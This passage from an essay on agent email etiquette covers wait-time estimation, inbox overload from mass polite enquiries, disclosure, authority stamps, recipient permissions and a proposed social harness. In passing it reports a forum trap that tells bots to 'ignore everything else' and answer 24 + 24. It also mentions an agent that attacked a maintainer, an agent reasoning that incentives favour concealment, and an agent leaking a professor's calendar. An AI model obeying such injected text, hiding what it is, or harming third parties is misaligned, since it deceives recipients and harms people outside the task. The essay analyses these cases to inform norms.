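Suppose users in a community wait 5 days on average, and their personal averages vary around this with a standard deviation of 1 day. Each user also waits longer on some occasions than on others, with a standard deviation of 3 days. If the agent has seen the homeowner wait an average of *m* days over *n* occasions, its best estimate of their usual wait, assuming that both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, is

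estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × 5, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + 9).

The 9 is 3² / 1², the variance between occasions divided by the variance between users. It means that the agent needs nine observations before the homeowner's own record counts as much as the community's average. If the homeowner has waited 1 day on average, the estimates are:

| Occasions observed | Weight on the homeowner's record | Estimated usual wait | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
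|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 days | 1.0 day |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 days | 0.9 days |
| 9 | 0.5 | 3 days | 0.7 days |
| 27 | 0.75 | 2 days | 0.5 days |

After three occasions, for instance, the estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. The formula keeps the agent from giving too much weight to a few impatient reminders.

The estimate adjusts slowly when someone changes their mind, however. Suppose that after 27 occasions the homeowner decides to be more patient and waits 5 days the next three times. The average over all 30 occasions is now 1.4 days, and the estimate rises only from 2 days to 2.2. The agent should therefore give older observations less weight, and it should replace the estimate if the homeowner says outright that they want to wait longer.

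The agent also needs a separate estimate for each kind of relationship. If 24 of the 27 reminders went to the homeowner's family, the agent has only three observations about builders.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the homeowner's habits. As the agent sees more of the homeowner's reminders, it becomes more confident and reminds Tom after 2 days instead of 4, although it has learned nothing new about Tom. The community's average has the same limitation, because it measures how long senders wait, not how long recipients think senders should wait.

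The agent therefore needs a separate minimum wait, *L*, that comes from the recipient's side:

wait = the larger of the estimate and *L*.

If *L* is 3 days for Tom, the agent waits 4 days when it has seen three of the homeowner's reminders and 3 days when it has seen 27. It never waits less than 3 days, however much it learns about the homeowner's impatience.

The best source for *L* is the recipient, who may have said "Give me until Friday" or published a guide, as the Linux developers do. If the recipient has done neither, the agent has to estimate what builders in general will accept, and the average is a poor choice. If builders want 3 days on average before a first reminder, with a standard deviation of 1 day, a reminder after 3 days comes too soon for half of them, while waiting 4 days reduces that to about one in six.

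## Should agents follow human etiquette or stricter rules?

An agent that waits four days and then sends Tom Harris a friendly reminder behaves as a considerate person would. That may not be enough. One argument for holding agents to stricter rules has five premises:

1. People put up with enquiries and reminders partly because few arrive, and few arrive because each one costs the sender effort.
2. An agent removes nearly all of that effort.
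3. People who use agents will therefore send far more messages.
4. The total will burden recipients, even if every sender is polite.
5. Nothing else will bring the total back down.

If all five hold, agents need limits that people have managed without.

### One inbox and 200 polite senders

Suppose Tom is one of 20 builders who do extensions in a town where 200 householders want a quote for one this month. Writing an enquiry by hand takes half an hour, so each householder writes to two builders, and Tom gets 200 × 2 / 20 = 20 enquiries. He has time to prepare 20 quotes a month, so he answers them all.

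Now give every householder an agent that writes to all 20 builders. Tom gets 200 enquiries and still answers 20, more or less at random. A week later, the other 180 agents each send one courteous reminder. The table assumes that he spends two minutes reading each message, and all the numbers are invented:

| | Enquiries to Tom | Reminders | Tom's reading time | Replies per householder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
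| By hand, two builders each | 20 | 0 | 40 min | 2 |
| Agents, all 20 builders | 200 | 180 | 12 h 40 min | 2 |
| Agents, all 20 builders, no reminders | 200 | 0 | 6 h 40 min | 2 |
| Agents, three builders each | 30 | 10 | 1 h 20 min | 2 |

As a group, the householders gain nothing from the extra messages, because the builders can prepare only a limited number of quotes. But each householder has a reason to send more, because if everyone else writes to two builders, one whose agent writes to all 20 gets about 19 replies. Customers who chase a builder every hour face the same problem.

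Banning reminders halves Tom's reading time, while limiting each agent to three builders cuts it by almost 90 per cent. So the number of people an agent contacts can matter more than how often it follows up. This result depends on the builders being busy. If each builder could prepare 60 quotes a month and every agent wrote to all 20 builders, each householder would get six replies, and the extra reading would have some benefit.

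### How much depends on effort

Besides effort, embarrassment and worry about reputation restrain people, as they did Milgram's students on the subway. Software feels neither, which strengthens the case for limits. But a text at 11 p.m. wakes Tom however little effort it took to write, and people have always had to avoid sending one. The argument supports stricter limits on how many people an agent contacts and how often, but it doesn't justify making agents more formal than people or having them keep different hours.

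Software has already made it free to send the same email to thousands of people. Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that Spamhaus, which tracks spam, defines it as unsolicited bulk email, whatever the content. Agents make that definition harder to apply because the recipient of one carefully tailored message cannot tell whether the sender wrote to three people or 3,000.

Sending an email still takes some effort if the user reads every draft. In *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026), a technology writer lets three agents sort his inbox but turns down the replies they draft. He wants to know what goes out in his name, but he finds reviewing the drafts tedious. A user who feels the same way can send fewer emails or stop reviewing the drafts, but only the first protects recipients.

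### Agents that write to strangers

The premise that agents will send far more messages is still a forecast. In late August and early September 2026, several people published emails that agents had sent them. Kgomo got one from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, a service whose agents can have their own email addresses and contact people. Christopher had found his publishing tool on the forum Hacker News. It criticised how he presented the tool against its competitors and offered to write him a paid memo on the subject within 72 hours. It disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer."

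The founder of the software product DB Pro published two similar messages, and the security expert Bruce Schneier posted two more in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Like the AI Village emails, these messages prove that agents write to strangers, but as Kgomo points out, they don't show how many people agents contacted or how often they followed up. The people who publish such emails also tend to be writers and developers with public addresses and an interest in AI, so they aren't typical recipients.

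Kgomo says he can dismiss an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but he stops to evaluate a plausible criticism of his own work. Better-written messages therefore take up more of the recipient's time. If Tom needed five minutes instead of two for each of his 380 messages, they would take him almost 32 hours. He could also no longer assume that a customer who sent a detailed enquiry had put some effort into it.

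### Can recipients' agents absorb the messages?

Tom could have an agent too. If it read all 380 messages and passed on the 20 enquiries that suited him best, he would be back to 40 minutes of reading, and he might get better jobs than if he chose at random. When a recipient has a good agent, extra messages use little more than computing time, so the argument for stricter rules mostly fails.

But the filter has to choose among 200 well-written enquiries, and the text doesn't reveal which householders are serious, so it will sometimes drop a customer Tom wanted. Siegler predicts that people will soon be saying "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" as an excuse. If he is right, silence will become even harder to interpret, because an unanswered email may mean that no person saw it. A reminder sent to the same address may go through the same filter.

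Filtering also leaves the whole burden on people without an agent, who may well include a two-person building firm. And agents that answer each other can generate their own traffic, which someone has to pay for even if nobody has to read it. For *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange a meeting between one student and one professor, a task that needs only a few messages. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking the slot. When Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor, the average was 19.

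### The case against special rules

Stricter rules could hurt the people who need agents most. A householder with dyslexia, poor English or two jobs might never write to a builder without an agent. If builders reject all mail from agents, or etiquette allows people three reminders and agents none, that householder is at a disadvantage to a richer neighbour whose human secretary faces neither restriction.

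This is a good objection to bans but a weak one to a limit of three builders, which is more than the householders in the example contacted by hand. Such a limit could also apply to everyone, whether or not they use an agent. Nobody had to state one before because the effort of contacting builders kept the number low.

Recipients may also care more about whether a message is useful than about who wrote it. Several readers of Schneier's blog found the first agent's email worth reading, and one wished agents would send them research-related emails too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has started receiving emails that begin "Hi, Tomasz or Tomasz's agent." In *Is This Tomasz's Agent?* (2026), he suggests the senders have decided not to care which of the two replies, and concludes, "The polite thing now is to assume the robot."

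Tunguz attributes the greeting to how much he writes about AI, so it may be rare elsewhere. His account also doesn't fit easily with experiments in which readers trusted a work email much less after learning that an AI had written it. People may accept an agent's help with a fact or a date but still dislike getting an opinion from one. Even useful messages can be too many to answer. All of Tom's 200 enquiries offer him work, and he still can't answer 180 of them.

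A rule that agents must never write to strangers would also stop them from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders or getting legal advice. Damien Charlotin, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that agents should contact outsiders for reasons like these.

### What an agent should disclose

A recipient may want to know what the agent is, whom it acts for and who will answer for its behaviour. The agents in these accounts were open about being AI but much vaguer about the rest. Kgomo could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had decided to contact him on that person's behalf. An agent calling itself Sam Ellis, which wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord, said that a human operator reviewed what it published. Kgomo notes that this doesn't mean a human had approved the email to Ord.

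One of the agents that wrote to Schneier signed itself "Tenner" and had been given 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It said in the first sentence of its email that it was an AI, but it didn't name a person responsible for it.

The homeowner's agent could cover all three points in its first email to Tom: "I'm an AI agent getting quotes for the owner of 14 Mill Lane. If I get anything wrong, please ring them on the number below." It doesn't need to repeat this in every message, but it should when someone new joins the thread.

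Knowing that an agent sent a message helps the recipient interpret it. A second reminder from a person suggests impatience, while one from an agent may reflect only a default setting. Hiding an agent's involvement also harms people who write their own emails, because recipients who can't tell the difference will start to suspect everyone of using an agent.

Agents have little incentive to disclose that they are agents, however. Tenner complained that websites block declared and undeclared bots alike, so "every incentive in that design points toward concealment." Recipients who delete every email labeled as coming from an agent create the same incentive. Agents will keep disclosing only if they get something in return, such as a fair reading, or if they are penalized for hiding.

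A name matters because people can easily blame software. Siegler ends by joking that anyone still waiting for his reply should blame his agent. He is the one receiving messages, but a sender could use the same excuse. Suppose Tom complains about a sixth reminder and the homeowner responds, "Sorry, that was my agent." If Tom accepts this, nobody is sanctioned, because the homeowner is excused and the software has nothing to lose. People would have little reason to keep a norm that anyone could break without consequences. The homeowner should therefore take the blame for the sixth reminder, even if the agent's involvement can explain it.

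### Limited authority and a named person

Kgomo proposes that an agent making first contact should have to carry a verifiable account of whose authority it is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop the agent. He imagines a stamp that mail servers could pass along with the message.

For the kitchen extension, the stamp might record that the agent acts for the homeowner, may ask three builders for quotes until 30 April and may send each of them one reminder. If the homeowner's email provider checked the stamp, it could refuse to send an enquiry to a fourth builder. Tom would also know from the stamp whom to ring.

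If 200 householders all had valid stamps, the stamps would help only if something also limited what each householder could authorise. A stamp also would not stop a user from giving an agent too much authority. The person who ran the agent that attacked a software maintainer might have authorised it to reply in any way, although the maintainer would at least have known whom to contact. Another drawback is that some people, such as whistleblowers, have good reasons not to be named.

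### Permissions set by the recipient

Tom could instead publish his own conditions in a form that agents can read before they write: "Enquiries by email only. One reminder, after five working days. No new work until June." If he closed his list after 20 enquiries, the other 180 agents would learn this at once and wouldn't need to send reminders. Here, letting recipients set the conditions has an advantage over any rule for senders, because only Tom knows how many quotes he can prepare.

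Some communities already set crude conditions for bots. The other agent that wrote to Schneier had examined the sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. By its own count, 257 of the 477 sites that responded required an application, and eight of these included an instruction for bots in the form. The largest of the eight tells any bot to ignore everything else and answer 24 + 24, so a model that obeys reveals that it is a bot. Such traps catch only naive agents, and they don't give well-behaved agents a way to join.

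Another option is to charge for contact. A commenter on Schneier's post suggests that bots could get past a website's checks by paying $0.00001 or solving a small computational puzzle. At that price, emailing a million people would cost $10, which would deter almost nobody. A fee that matched half an hour of effort would have to be several dollars, and poorer customers would feel it most. Tom could refund everyone he answers, but in a busy month he answers only 20 of the 200.

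Permissions don't stop agents that ignore them, and most people will never publish any. Permissions also need exceptions, because someone still has to be able to tell Tom about his loose scaffolding, and a landlord should not be able to escape complaints by refusing messages from agents.

### A social harness

The software around a model that supplies its memory and tools is called a harness. Existing harnesses mainly manage an agent's dealings with its own user. Chugh and colleagues argue that agents also need a social harness for dealing with other people's agents, and propose one with five layers:

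| Layer | What it does | In the builder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signs each message, so that others can verify the agent and whom it acts for | An impostor can't cancel the site visit |
| Communication | Delivers group messages reliably and in order | Tom's agent and the architect's agent see the same proposals in the same order |
| Personal firewall | Checks messages against the user's policies and the sender's authority | Tom's agent disregards a threat of bad reviews |
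| Shared norms | Fix who may speak next, about what, and when the exchange ends | Once everyone has confirmed the visit, the agents stop writing |
| Institutions | Inspect signed records and impose consequences | An agent that lied loses access |

For important tasks, the shared norms are written as a contract, meaning a precise protocol that software can check. A contract for arranging meetings could require messages to stop once the booking is complete, and specify how many people must attend and who may postpone. In the researchers' tests, one agent that kept making excuses often delayed a group meeting beyond the requested week, because nobody had settled the last two points.

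Better messaging tools alone had mixed results. In one test, a professor's agent had to find a time for five teaching assistants. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and talked in separate conversations, they used an average of 237 messages and succeeded in five of ten runs. With group messaging, they used 10 messages and succeeded in 60 per cent. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the professor's agent, group messaging reduced messages from 204 to 46, but success also fell, from 90 to 80 per cent. With so few runs, the differences in success may be due to chance, but the drop in messages is clearly real. The agents still talked over each other, so the researchers want rules about who speaks when.

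Their tests also include a case where polite requests cause harm only in combination. Students' agents each asked about the professor's availability on a single weekday, so whoever was behind the requests could piece together the whole week. The professor's agent disclosed free times and named events on the calendar in every run. No single request looked wrong, so a check on each message would probably miss the problem. Chugh and colleagues would leave such cases to institutions that can inspect the records, but only after the information has been disclosed.

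The experiments show that agents fail without a social harness, but they don't test whether the proposed harness works. The proposal also assumes that everyone has an agent with compatible software, and Tom, reading his phone on a roof, doesn't have one. A contract that ends a conversation properly doesn't stop 200 conversations from starting. The researchers leave open who should write the contracts, who should set the penalties and how much the checking would slow agents down.

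### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers can also build consideration for recipients into the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model acting with care considers the situation of everyone its actions affect, respects social and professional norms, and produces dependable work. An email from the homeowner's agent affects Tom, so the agent should consider his situation too. The update also added a default on following social norms.

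Some of the guidance concerns messages to other people. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), information that suits a private answer to the user may not belong in an email. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on angry emails. The model can mention that the user might later regret sending such an email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

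A model that follows relevant norms by default still has to work out which norms are relevant and what they require. It must judge how long to wait for Tom's quote and whether a second reminder would be too much. It must also judge tone, because OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer, so the model has to rely on the norms default to keep a homeowner's preference for bluntness out of emails to Tom.

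According to Mowshowitz, users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. An annoyed builder is arguably a side effect of getting a quote, so the homeowner may be able to waive a safeguard that partly protects Tom. Other rules against harm still apply, and Mowshowitz relays Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no practical difference. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

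Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies even more on judgement. It distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude acts for its principals but should still care about other people's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. This is close to what a human agent owes a third party, with some kindness added, and fits the case of the homeowner's agent and Tom well. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but need not obey them, according to a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*.

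Anthropic does not intend the constitution to be "a rigid legal document". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, it cares less about Claude's ethical theories than about how Claude acts in a specific situation, and hopes that people from many traditions would find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy". A model with those qualities would probably choose a suitable tone for Tom or Reza, where a fixed rule would often be wrong.

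Judging each conversation on its own helps less with the crowded inbox, because each of the 200 agents sees only its own householder's request, and one more polite enquiry looks harmless. But many of those agents will run on the same few models and will tend to make the same choice. When a model writes to all 20 builders, it is in effect setting a policy for everyone who gives it that task. It should therefore consider what would happen if every agent with the same task did the same, which in this example would lead it to write to only two or three builders. Developers are the obvious people to build this in, because their defaults apply to every copy of the model at once, so no householder loses out by being the only one to hold back.
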